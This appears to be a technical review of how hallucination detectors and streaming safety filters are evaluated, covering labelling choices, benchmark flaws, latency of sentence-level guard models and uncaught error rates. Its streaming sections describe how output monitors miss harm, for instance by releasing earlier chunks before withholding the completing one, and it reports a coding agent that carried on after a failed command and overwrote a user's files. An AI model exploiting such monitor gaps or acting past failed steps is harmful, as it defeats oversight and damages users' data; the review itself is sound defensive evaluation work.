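Many benchmarks label each answer only as hallucinated or not, which puts contradictions, unsupported additions and faulty reasoning in one class. A detector's score then depends on how common each type is in the benchmark. In Demir and Canbaz's test on New York court decisions, Llama 3.3 70B had a recall of 0.96 on claims that contradicted a decision and 0.51 on claims that merely lacked a basis in one.

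Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on the definition. Valjakka and colleagues used different prompts to have GPT-5.4 label the same 300 answers from a Mistral model. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the short reference answer didn't support. Another limited it to contradictions and false details, and accepted correct details that were missing from the reference. A human annotator had found 147 of the answers free of factual errors. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of these under the first prompt and 40 under the second.

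Changing the prompt raised one judge model's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.021 to 0.619. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and two human annotators reached 0.808 on part of the same test. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa was similar with both prompts, at 0.693 and 0.706. Two testers who use the same instructions with different judges could therefore get very different labels.

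Studies also treat refusals differently. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, Li and colleagues leave such answers out of OpenHalDet's main scores, and Valjakka and colleagues count them as acceptable. The choice can affect a large part of a test. When Janiak and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B five sample answers and asked it the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, it refused to answer 692 of them.

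### ROUGE and long answers

The usual form of ROUGE for labelling answers, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. If the answer has $n$ words, the reference has $m$ and the shared series has $L$, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

An answer that scores below a cut-off counts as a hallucination. The studies that Valjakka and colleagues surveyed used cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5.

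Janiak and colleagues give the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer was "1813", and the model replied with a correct 12-word sentence that named the author and ended in "1813". Its word-overlap score is 2/13, or 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination at a cut-off of 0.3. Another model wrongly answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes", which scores 0.5 and passes. When the reference is a single word, every correct answer of six or more words scores below 0.3.

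The best cut-off therefore depends on how long the answers are. Valjakka and colleagues' models could write up to about 100 tokens, and the cut-offs that agreed best with the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07. Even at those cut-offs, agreement with the labels was only 0.40 to 0.48, measured by kappa.

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgment by having three people check 200 of a Mistral model's answers to NQ-Open questions. ROUGE caught 96% of the hallucinations, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations (its precision). GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, also caught 96%, with a precision of 74%. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE's precision as high, which contradicts the paper's published figures.

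The 40% figure is too low for ordinary answers because Janiak and colleagues chose cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Across all of this model's answers to three question sets, ROUGE's precision averaged 63%, measured against the judge's labels.

ROUGE can even mislead readers about whether a model improved. The Mistral model's accuracy on NQ-Open questions rose from 7.8% to 20.9% by ROUGE after it saw five examples of short answers, but fell slightly by the judge's labels, from 39.0% to 35.8%. The examples probably made its answers shorter but not more accurate.

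These labels also affect how well a detector scores. The table gives AUROCs for detectors on the Mistral model's answers to NQ-Open questions, which it answered without example answers in the prompt. Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied the model's internal states are.

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
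| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Janiak and colleagues' headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, from 0.852 to 0.584. They calculated it by dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score gives a drop of 31%, but perplexity lost about three-quarters of its lead over guessing, which would score 0.5.

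The ranking of the detectors changes too, with semantic entropy moving from fifth of the six to first. Answer length does best on ROUGE labels because ROUGE penalises long answers, so the detector and the labels measure much the same thing. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in the model's answers four times, an AUROC of 0.852 rose to 0.964, although the repetition added no new facts.

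ROUGE doesn't always flatter detectors. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity averaged 0.715 with ROUGE labels and 0.725 with the judge's.

Length also helps somewhat in detecting wrong answers, which tended to be longer. When the Mistral model had example answers to follow, the average length of several sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 on the judge's labels, better than Eigenscore (0.694) and close to semantic entropy (0.732). Eigenscore also had a correlation of 0.89 with length on this model, so it may add little to a count of tokens. Researchers can easily check this by including length as a baseline, and they have good reason to, since a rule based on length had perfect recall on the finance test PHANTOM.

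### Hallucination rates from 2.5% to 93%

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The share of answers labelled as hallucinations varied 37-fold across the three question sets. Cherif also chose a threshold for each detector on one set and applied it to the others. The table shows the best resulting average F1 and, for comparison, the F1 from flagging every answer.

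| Questions | Share labelled bad | Best F1 with a threshold from another set | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 2.5% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 93% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Cherif sensibly concludes that operators need to set thresholds separately for each domain. A more basic problem is that, on the two sets with many hallucinations, the detectors did worse on average than a filter that flags every answer, so an F1 of 0.82 or 0.85 is not evidence that they worked.

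Some samples also contain very few bad answers. On ARC-Challenge, one model gave five and the other three gave none, which left 18 of the study's 72 AUROCs undefined. Perfect scores on 50 of these questions would be surprising for models of this size, so the automatic comparison with the answer key may have missed some errors.

TruthfulQA has the opposite problem, because the four models produced only 14 good answers between them. Cherif writes that the set's high hallucination rate gives plenty of examples for a reliable AUROC, but AUROC compares bad answers with good ones, so it needs enough of both. The study's highest AUROC, 0.915, comes from one model's answers to this set and therefore depends on at most 14 good answers.

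Even which detector scores best depends on how the results are combined. When Cherif pooled all 600 answers, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.638 for a consistency check. When Cherif averaged the AUROCs for each combination of model and question set, the consistency check led by 0.686 to 0.627. Pooling also raises a detector's AUROC for giving TruthfulQA answers higher scores than ARC-Challenge answers, even if it can't separate good answers from bad ones within either set.

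Cherif claims that three of the six detectors (semantic entropy, an LLM judge and a check against retrieved documents) gave correct answers higher risk scores than hallucinations. Cherif reversed their scores after seeing the test labels, which turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. After the reversal, the pooled AUROCs were 0.527, 0.510 and 0.454, so before it they were 0.473, 0.490 and 0.546. The document check had been slightly better than chance overall, and the reversal made it worse than chance.

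With 600 answers, a detector that scored answers at random would usually get a result between about 0.45 and 0.55. The pooled results are therefore at least as consistent with detectors that have almost no signal as with detectors whose signal is reversed. An operator should still check the direction of a detector's scores on a few labelled answers, because a reversed detector would block good answers and pass bad ones.

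### Invented errors and natural ones

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset that includes false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. On RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, which contain errors that models made unprompted, F1 was between 0.66 and 0.69. Part of the gap arises because half of HaluEval's answers are false, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+. If half of TRIVIA+'s answers were false and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its F1 there would be about 0.74.

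Labels can also be wrong when errors are invented. Chen and colleagues point out that a model told to write a falsehood may fail to do so, and that an answer meant to be correct may contain an error.

Tests with natural errors aren't necessarily representative either. Belikova and Rykov describe a middle category of benchmarks, built under conditions that make mistakes likely. For PsiloQA, for example, a model had to answer questions without the text it needed. Other builders select from the finished answers. Pandit and colleagues, for instance, graded MedHallu's items by how many models each one fooled.

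To find more hallucinations for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. When the reference answer is one word, a correct answer of 20 or more words also scores below 0.1, so the filter probably selected for long answers as well as wrong ones.

The alternative is to read many ordinary outputs. For *HalluPeer*, two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations. They didn't see any detector's output, so the test doesn't favour errors that detectors already find. But 20 errors allow only a rough estimate of recall. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them, which is consistent with a true recall between about 62% and 97%.

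### Leaked answers and automatic labels

A detector can also score well because the test reveals the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors, most of which read a model's internal states, on six datasets. It reports that in four of the datasets, including HaluEval, the model's prompt contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer. A detector that reads internal states could then pick up differences in wording between the two answers without measuring whether the model was uncertain.

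A baseline built as a check compares only the wording of the answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. This shows how much wording could reveal about whether an answer is hallucinated. It doesn't show that other detectors relied on wording, because the baseline uses the reference answer directly.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The leak may not explain the whole drop, because the new answers also replaced ChatGPT's invented errors with natural ones. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on the original HaluEval, so not every detector benefited from the leak. Testers can avoid this kind of leak by showing one answer at a time, as Pandit and colleagues did with MedHallu.

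Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report results on RAGTruth, where the prompt doesn't contain the answers. Their conclusion that no detector beats chance there is too strong, because one that measures how much the model's internal states vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78. They say every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their own results include that 0.78 and another detector's 0.39.

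The source of the labels may also affect scores. DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, whose labels come from an automatic judge, but only 0.47 and 0.46 on RAGTruth, which people labelled. The two tests differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the probes learned patterns in the judge's verdicts, though that would be a natural result of training on them. The LLM judge on TRIVIA+ also scored much higher when the labels had probably come from a similar judge.

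Automatic labels also get worse as answers get longer. The three judges that agreed best with Valjakka and colleagues' human labels disagreed with those labels on 4% to 5% of answers with at most 32 tokens, but on 20% to 23% of answers cut off by the length limit. A researcher who validates a judge on short answers can't assume that it will label long ones as accurately.

### Thresholds chosen on the test

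A tester who tries many thresholds on the test answers and reports the best one will overstate how well the detector works on new answers. Valjakka and colleagues measured this effect for two text-similarity scores used to label answers. They first picked the threshold with the highest kappa on all 300 answers from a model. Then they split the answers into three parts, chose the threshold on two parts and applied it to the third.

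| Score | Answers from | Kappa, threshold from the test answers | Kappa, threshold from other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Llama-3-8B | 0.403 | 0.353 |
| ROUGE-L | Gemma-2-9B | 0.483 | 0.473 |
| ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B | 0.412 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore | Llama-3-8B | 0.387 | 0.318 |
| BERTScore | Gemma-2-9B | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| BERTScore | Mistral-7B | 0.415 | 0.394 |

The advantage ranged from zero to 0.07, which is small compared with the effect of bad labels but larger than many of the gaps between competing detectors. It would probably be larger on a smaller test, or with a separate threshold for each of several categories. It would also be larger on a different kind of text, because all three parts here came from the same model and the same sets of questions.

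### What a report should state

A shared benchmark such as OpenHalDet removes many of these differences between the detectors it tests, but its scores still aren't comparable with another benchmark's.

Several of the researchers recommend what to disclose. Valjakka and colleagues ask for the definition of an error and a check of automatic labels against human ones. Belikova and Rykov ask for the source of any training labels, the method for setting thresholds and the rule for combining verdicts. Chen and colleagues want the number of annotators, their expertise and how often they disagreed. Together with the problems above, this suggests a minimum for anyone who publishes a detector's score:

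- the number of bad and acceptable answers, and the recall and false positive rate at a stated threshold
- the definition of a bad answer, including how it treats refusals and true details that the source doesn't mention
- the unit scored, and how verdicts on claims or spans become a verdict on the answer
- which models wrote the answers, whether the errors were natural or invented, and how the builders selected them
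- who or what labelled the answers, and how often the labels matched independent human judgments on a sample
- what the detector could see, such as a source document or search results
- which data the testers used to train the detector and to set its threshold and the direction of its scores
- the results for flagging everything and for a simple rule based on length

A short paragraph can give most of the details needed to compare detector scores. For example, a bank might report that it took 1,000 random answers from its chatbot's logs, and that two employees independently found 60 that contradicted the fee schedule. The detector had access to the schedule and used a threshold chosen on last month's answers. It flagged 45 of the 60 and 47 of the other 940. A rule that flagged the longest answers caught 14 of the 60 at the same false positive rate.

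A second bank with a similar chatbot that makes errors in only 2% of its answers could work out from this that about 23% of the detector's flags would be correct. It couldn't work that out from the F1 score of 0.59 alone.

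## What a filter can still stop once text is streaming

Once an answer is streaming, a filter can stop only the part that hasn't appeared yet, while a filter that checks the answer before any of it is shown can block all of it. A detector's recall doesn't show how much of a bad answer the user has already read when the detector flags it.

### Three ways to release an answer

A product can hold the whole answer until the check finishes, which is safest but leaves the customer looking at an empty screen. It can check and release the answer in pieces, which shortens the wait, but the filter can't stop a piece that is already on the screen. Or it can show the whole answer at once and withdraw it if it fails the check. This is fastest, but any harmful text can only be deleted after it has appeared.

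Cloud providers let their customers choose whether to check text before or after users see it. Amazon's service holds each chunk for checking by default. In its asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, and a failed check stops only the chunks that follow. That mode can't mask personal details because the user would already have seen them. In its 2025 Azure documentation, Microsoft described a similar asynchronous filter and promised a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 250 tokens of English.

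Some chatbots erase answers they have already begun to display. In January 2025, The Guardian reported that a reader in Mexico had asked DeepSeek's chatbot whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The chatbot began to write about the crackdown on protests in Hong Kong and the persecution of human rights lawyers, but the app then replaced the text with a suggestion to talk about math, coding and logic. The newspaper still quoted from the erased text.

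Deleting a message from the screen has no effect on what someone has already read, copied or photographed. A program that receives the text directly may already have logged it, forwarded it or run it as code, and a voice assistant can't take back a spoken sentence. Deletion can still help with long texts, because few people could memorize a page of instructions in the seconds before it disappears. It helps much less with a wrong dose or fee, which takes only a moment to read.

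### What each design costs in time

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that checks each sentence of an answer while the main model writes the next one. A buffer keeps each sentence off the screen until the sentence passes the check. The paper compares this design with checking once at the end and with pausing the main model for every check.

Suppose an answer has $N$ tokens in $M$ sentences, the main model writes $v$ tokens a second, and each check takes $D$ seconds. Writing the answer takes $N/v$ seconds. With one check at the end, or with a pause after every sentence, the total times are

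$$T_{\text{post}} = \frac{N}{v} + D, \qquad T_{\text{block}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD$$

In SentGuard's design, a check adds to the wait only if it takes longer than writing the next sentence. If $\Delta$ is the extra time,

$$T_{\text{async}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\left(0,\ D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right)$$

The final $D$ is there because no sentence follows the last one, so nothing overlaps with its check.

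The average answer in Yu and colleagues' test has 160 tokens and 16 sentences, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. The sentences are short because the software also splits text at commas. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the main model writes the answer in 3.20 seconds and each sentence in 0.20 seconds. This is much longer than a check takes, so $\Delta$ is zero.

| Design | First text appears | Answer complete and checked | On screen if only the last sentence is bad |
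|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer, check once | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | nothing |
| Pause and check after each sentence | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 15 sentences |
| SentGuard's buffer | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 15 sentences |
| Show at once, check at the end | 0.02 s | 3.24 s | all 16 sentences |

SentGuard's buffer takes no longer overall than holding the answer, and the first sentence appears three seconds earlier, as long as the main model writes fewer than about 278 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fall behind and the formula gives a total delay of 107 milliseconds (Yu and colleagues report 102.5), far less than the 576 milliseconds added by pausing. These figures are calculated from replayed answers, and in a live service a busy guard model could take longer than 36 milliseconds.

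With a check this fast, a product that shows text immediately could delete the bad sentence 0.04 seconds after its last word appeared. A slower judge, such as gpt-6-sol, which takes about two seconds per check, would leave a ten-token sentence up long enough for someone to read it. The 160-token answer has only about 640 characters, so even a warning that met Microsoft's promise could arrive after the answer had finished.

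Kavumba and colleagues estimate how many more tokens go out while a filter is still deciding. If a check takes $r$ seconds and the main model needs $g$ seconds per token, the number is

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \left\lceil \frac{r}{g} \right\rceil - 1\right)$$

Their own 8-billion-parameter filter takes 9.5 milliseconds per check, and the fastest main model they tested takes 9.8 milliseconds per token, so $L$ is zero. If a judge takes two seconds per check and the main model writes 50 tokens a second, $L$ is 99.

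A streaming filter can also save computing power, because the main model stops writing when a check fails. SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test.

### When the beginning looks different from the whole

If only the sixteenth sentence of an answer is harmful, a filter can release the first 15 and still prevent the harm. But some answers are harmful only as a whole. If the steps of a dangerous procedure look innocent until the last one reveals its purpose, a filter that blocks the last step has already released the others.

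Even a simple word filter has this problem. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks any text containing both "color" and "shape" as whole words. Suppose the model sends "color", "s", "color" and "shape" in four chunks, with spaces after the second and third. The filter releases the first three chunks and withholds the fourth, which completes the blocked pair.

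The same example shows how a streaming filter can raise a false alarm even when it is right about the text so far. After the first chunk the text contains the word "color", but after the second it contains only "colors", which doesn't match the rule. "Shape" could likewise have become "shapes" if the model had continued. A check of the finished text would then have passed it, but the streaming filter had to decide before the next letter arrived. Rereading all the text so far wouldn't prevent this, because the next letter would still be missing. Frost proves that the streaming filter always makes the same decision as one that rereads, and found no disagreement in 101,653 test cases.

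Detectors that judge meaning also react too early. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a filter that stops at "how to overdose" when the text is about preventing overdoses. They tested filters on four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with GPT-4o writing the answers. A small Qwen3Guard model that read the request and the complete answer led to wrongful refusals in 17.1% of cases, compared with 28.4% for the streaming version of the same size.

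When the streaming filter flags a token, a second model predicts roughly how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe", which reduced wrongful refusals to 7.2%. The main model keeps writing while the second model reasons, and the reasoning and verdict can take up to 1,024 tokens. Unless the product holds back the new text during that time, the customer can read well past the flagged token.

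### Teaching a detector where harm begins

Most training sets label whole answers, so they don't show a streaming detector where the harm starts. Labeling every token of a harmful answer "harmful" is a shortcut, but it teaches the detector to treat ordinary opening words such as "The" as signs of harm.

Yu and colleagues instead marked the first sentence that contains evidence of harm. They trained SentGuard on partial answers, labelling those that stop before this sentence as safe and those that include it as unsafe. On WildGuardTest, a public set of harmful and harmless answers, SentGuard caught 89% of the harmful ones within two sentences, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete answers.

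Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, avoid the annotation by letting the detector estimate where harm begins. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer has a target of 1. In later rounds, the target for token $t$ is

$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the share of the total rise in predicted risk that had occurred by token $t$ in the previous round, and $\beta$ gets smaller each round. If a quarter of the rise came by token 50 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the target at token 50 is 0.4. This method is weak because the detector learns from its own earlier predictions. If its predicted risk rose at an alarming but harmless word in one round, it may place the start of the harm there in the next.

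### Predicting harm that hasn't appeared

StreamGuard, a filter by Kavumba and colleagues, estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. In their example, an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector that looks for harm in the text so far may let this through, because it contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should flag it, because most ways of finishing the sentence would be harmful.

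To train it, Kavumba and colleagues stop an answer at token $t$ and have four language models write four continuations each. Qwen3Guard then scores each completed answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average becomes StreamGuard's target:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} h_k$$

where $h_k$ is the harm score of the answer with continuation $k$. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. In use, StreamGuard doesn't write any continuations. It reads each new token, estimates the target directly and blocks the answer after two scores in a row above 0.5.

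These predictions depend on which models write the continuations. Kavumba and colleagues tested this on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of them by the end of that sentence. A version trained only on continuations from a small Llama model flagged 93.8% by then, and a version trained only on continuations from a small Qwen model flagged 85.9%. The filter would probably block too often in a product whose own model is more cautious than the models used in training.

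Using the highest of the 16 scores as the target, instead of the average, raised the share flagged in time to 95.1%. But it also raised the false positive rate on XSTest, whose harmless answers resemble harmful ones, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

Predicting harm also makes errors harder to find. When StreamGuard blocks an answer after seven words, nobody knows whether the main model would have written anything harmful. An operator could find out only by letting the model finish some of the blocked answers without showing them to the customer.

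### What streaming costs in accuracy

StreamGuard's F1 is slightly lower than a good full-text guard model's. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of three filters, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The first column averages six public tests, the next three use the 813 harmful answers, and the last uses XSTest.

| Filter | Average F1 | Flagged in time | Flagged late | Missed | False positive rate |
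|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 0.819 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.804 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, full text | 0.836 | – | – | – | – |

"In time" is a generous label because it includes flags on the last word of the harmful sentence. If a product shows each token as it arrives, the customer may have read the whole sentence by then. The test also gives little evidence about harm that comes late, since the harmful sentence comes first in 91% of the answers. Kavumba and colleagues report an F1 of 0.975 on these answers, but all of them are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score 1.

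Yu and colleagues ran several guard models on five tests, checking the text after every sentence. They counted a good answer as a false alarm if a model flagged it at any point. For every model except SentGuard, the average is calculated from the model's results on each test.

| Guard model | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Average sentence of first flag | Good answers flagged at any point | F1 on full text |
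|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 1.7 | 7.4% | 0.887 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 69.6% | 4.6 | 9.3% | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, full-text version | 77.9% | 3.3 | 18.5% | 0.885 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 3.5 | 17.8% | 0.861 |

SentGuard and the full-text version of Qwen3Guard have almost the same F1 on complete answers, but Qwen3Guard raises more than twice as many false alarms as SentGuard when it judges partial ones. The gap is widest on StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues' own test, which includes the main model's reasoning as well as its answers. Qwen3Guard's F1 of 0.953 on the complete texts means it wrongly flagged at most about 7.5% of the harmless ones. When it checked the same texts sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones at some point, so an operator can't turn a full-text guard model into a streaming filter just by running it more often.

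Yu and colleagues don't give a streaming F1 for SentGuard, but their other figures imply about 0.97 on StreamSafe, compared with 0.987 on full text. SentGuard was trained on data similar to StreamSafe, so this test favors it. On other benchmarks, it wrongly flagged from 4.5% of good answers (WildGuardTest) to 15.2% (SafeRLHF).

If 200 of 10,000 answers were harmful, SentGuard would catch about 181 of them within two sentences and interrupt about 725 harmless ones. The harmless answers in these tests are often about dangerous subjects, so it should interrupt fewer of them in ordinary traffic.

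*PGuard*, from November 2026, reports how often filters flagged more ordinary traffic. Its own filter reads the main model's internal states instead of running a separate model. Depending on the version, it flagged 0.14% to 0.24% of the answers in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and 4.4% to 5.4% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.12% in Alpaca and 1.9% in WildChat.

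On eight tests of harmful answers, the best version of PGuard had an average F1 of 0.860. Qwen3Guard averaged 0.866 on full text and 0.830 when streaming. The streaming version did better than the full-text version on SafeRLHF (0.930 versus 0.909) and XSTest (0.890 versus 0.827), but much worse on S-Eval (0.633 versus 0.785).

Of the harmful answers PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text (16 tokens of a 160-token answer) and 92.3% within the first fifth. Its developers don't compare these flags with the point where the harm begins, so some flags may be predictions made before any harm appears, like StreamGuard's.

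Early flags can also be unstable. PGuard's simplest version judges each token separately, and its risk score stayed above 0.5 for 50 tokens in a row in only 60% to 69% of the answers it flagged, compared with about 93% for a version that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. A filter that blocks at the first high score will therefore stop some answers that it would have scored as safe a few words later. StreamGuard reduces this problem by requiring two high scores in a row, but if the product shows text immediately, at least one suspicious token reaches the user.

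Not every operator can use these filters. PGuard slowed the main model's output by less than 3%, but customers of a closed model can't use it or other detectors that read internal states. Qwen3Guard-Stream needs only the text, but according to Qwen, it expects that text in the token format of the Qwen3 models, so operators of other models have to convert the output as it arrives.

### Checks before an agent acts

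A chatbot can correct a wrong sentence in the next one, but an agent can also run commands, send messages or make payments, which it may be unable to undo.

In July 2025, Ars Technica reported that a user had asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Windows renames a file when a command moves it to a folder that doesn't exist. According to the user's reconstruction, each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last. A filter on the agent's final message, a long apology, could have checked it only after the files were lost.

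Tool calls are in one way easier to check than chat, because the filter can wait for the complete command. Nothing happens until the agent's software runs it, and nobody is waiting to read it as it appears. A filter that checked the command as it streamed might raise a false alarm. For example, `rm -rf /tmp/cache` deletes a folder of temporary files, but its first eight characters, `rm -rf /`, are an instruction to delete everything on the computer.

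The software must therefore wait for the filter's result before it runs any tool call, so a product can't filter tool calls asynchronously even if it filters chat that way. In the bank's assistant, the filter must check a transfer before the payment system receives it.

A guard model that only reads the command may not be enough. Moving files is an ordinary request, and no policy on harmful text would have flagged the commands that destroyed the user's files. A useful check would have looked on the computer for the destination folder. Yu and colleagues recommend combining SentGuard with permission checks on tools, and with human review where the risk is high. An operator can also make actions easier to reverse, for example by moving deleted files to a recycling folder or delaying large payments for an hour.

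## What reaches users when no filter catches it

A model makes the same mistakes and has the same dangerous abilities whether or not a filter checks its output, so what reaches users depends on both how often the model errs and how much the filter misses.

### The uncaught share

If a share $e$ of a model's outputs is bad and the filter's recall is $R$, the share of outputs that are bad and get through is

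$$u = e(1-R)$$

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 erred in 30.2% of judged cases even when it could search the web. A filter with a recall of 0.75 would miss a quarter of those errors, so users would see errors in 7.6% of all cases.

| Model's error rate | Uncaught at recall 0.25 | At recall 0.75 | At recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.2% | 22.7% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
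| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Users see as many errors from a model that errs 2% of the time with a poor filter as from one that errs 30.2% of the time with an excellent filter. The poor filter will usually also block fewer good answers.

The formula counts uncaught errors as a share of everything the model writes. If the filter blocks what it flags, users see fewer outputs, and errors make up a larger share of what they do see. With a false positive rate of $F$, that share is

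$$\frac{e(1-R)}{e(1-R)+(1-e)(1-F)}$$

When GPT-4o judged medical answers without a source, its recall was about 0.75 and its false positive rate about 0.29. If a model gave wrong answers 30.2% of the time, a filter with those rates would block 43% of its answers, and 13% of the answers that reached users would be wrong.

### What HalluHard counts as an error

The HalluHard benchmark, released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

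In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of claims whose cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support them. Software extracts the claims from each answer, searches the web and downloads the full text of likely sources, including PDFs. A GPT-5-mini model then judges each claim. In programming, the rate is the share of answers that contain an invented package, import or function. The 30.2% is the average of these four rates: 33.0% of claims in law, 29.6% of claims in research, 29.2% of claims in medicine and 29.0% of answers in programming.

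A rate per claim can make long answers look safer than they are. Two postgraduate students who checked ten of the research answers by hand found more than 120 claims in them. If each answer has 12 claims, and each claim independently has a 7.6% chance of being an uncaught error, 61% of answers will contain at least one such error. Errors probably cluster in the same answers, so the real share would be lower.

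The automatic judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the students on 97.0% of verdicts about whether a source exists, but on only 87.9% of verdicts about whether the source supports the claim. If it misjudged supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, the 29.6% measured on research questions would correspond to a true rate of about 23%. It is also instructed to fail a claim if the source supports only part of it, and a legal citation if the year or page number is wrong, so some claims that count as hallucinations are true.

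HalluHard is designed to be hard. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 models without web search hallucinate in only about 1% of claims on LongFact, an older test about well-documented subjects. A detector with a recall of 0.75 would miss hallucinations amounting to 0.25% of all claims on that test. Error rates on the two tests differ by a factor of about 30, so the formula is of little use until an operator measures the error rate on the product's own traffic.

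### Why recall may not carry over

If the recall in the formula is taken from another test, it may describe different kinds of error. GPT-4o's recall of 0.75 was for false medical answers that a small model wrote on request. In HalluHard, stronger models made errors without being asked to, often while citing a real source.

Fan and colleagues' results on research questions show how much this can matter. Suppose a filter looks up every citation and catches every claim whose source doesn't exist or doesn't match its citation, but never reads the source. The last two rows of the table are calculated for this case from the published rates for Claude Opus 4.5.

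| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with any error | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Claims with a faulty citation | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Recall of the lookup filter | 46% | 24% |
| Uncaught share | 45.4% | 22.6% |

Adding search cuts the model's errors by almost two-thirds, but it mostly removes errors that were easy to catch, so the same filter's recall falls by about half. An operator who applied the recall measured before adding search (0.46) to the new error rate would expect 16% of claims to be uncaught errors, but the true figure is 22.6%.

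Uncaught errors can also reappear later in a conversation. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in models' first answers to research questions appeared again in later answers, because a model's input includes its own earlier text. Hiding an answer from the user may not prevent this if the product keeps the text in the conversation history.

### Lowering the error rate

Halving a model's error rate also halves the share of its answers that contain an uncaught error, whatever the filter's recall. Raising a filter's recall from 0.75 to 0.875 would have the same effect. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate on HalluHard, which was 60.0% without search. On programming questions, however, search raised the model's rate from 25.7% to 29.0%.

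Reasoning before answering reduced hallucination in some models. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its legal claims without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5.

Models can also decline to answer. In a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented works and guessed about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a few traces of a work in the training data are enough to prompt a guess.

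The models in Fan and colleagues' results date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that false claims fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Moonshot's own stress test. With a detector whose recall is 0.75, the uncaught share would fall from 5.9% to 2.1%. The stress test uses different prompts from HalluHard, so we can't conclude from the 8.3% that Kimi K3.1 Pro is more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5.

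### Software packages that don't exist

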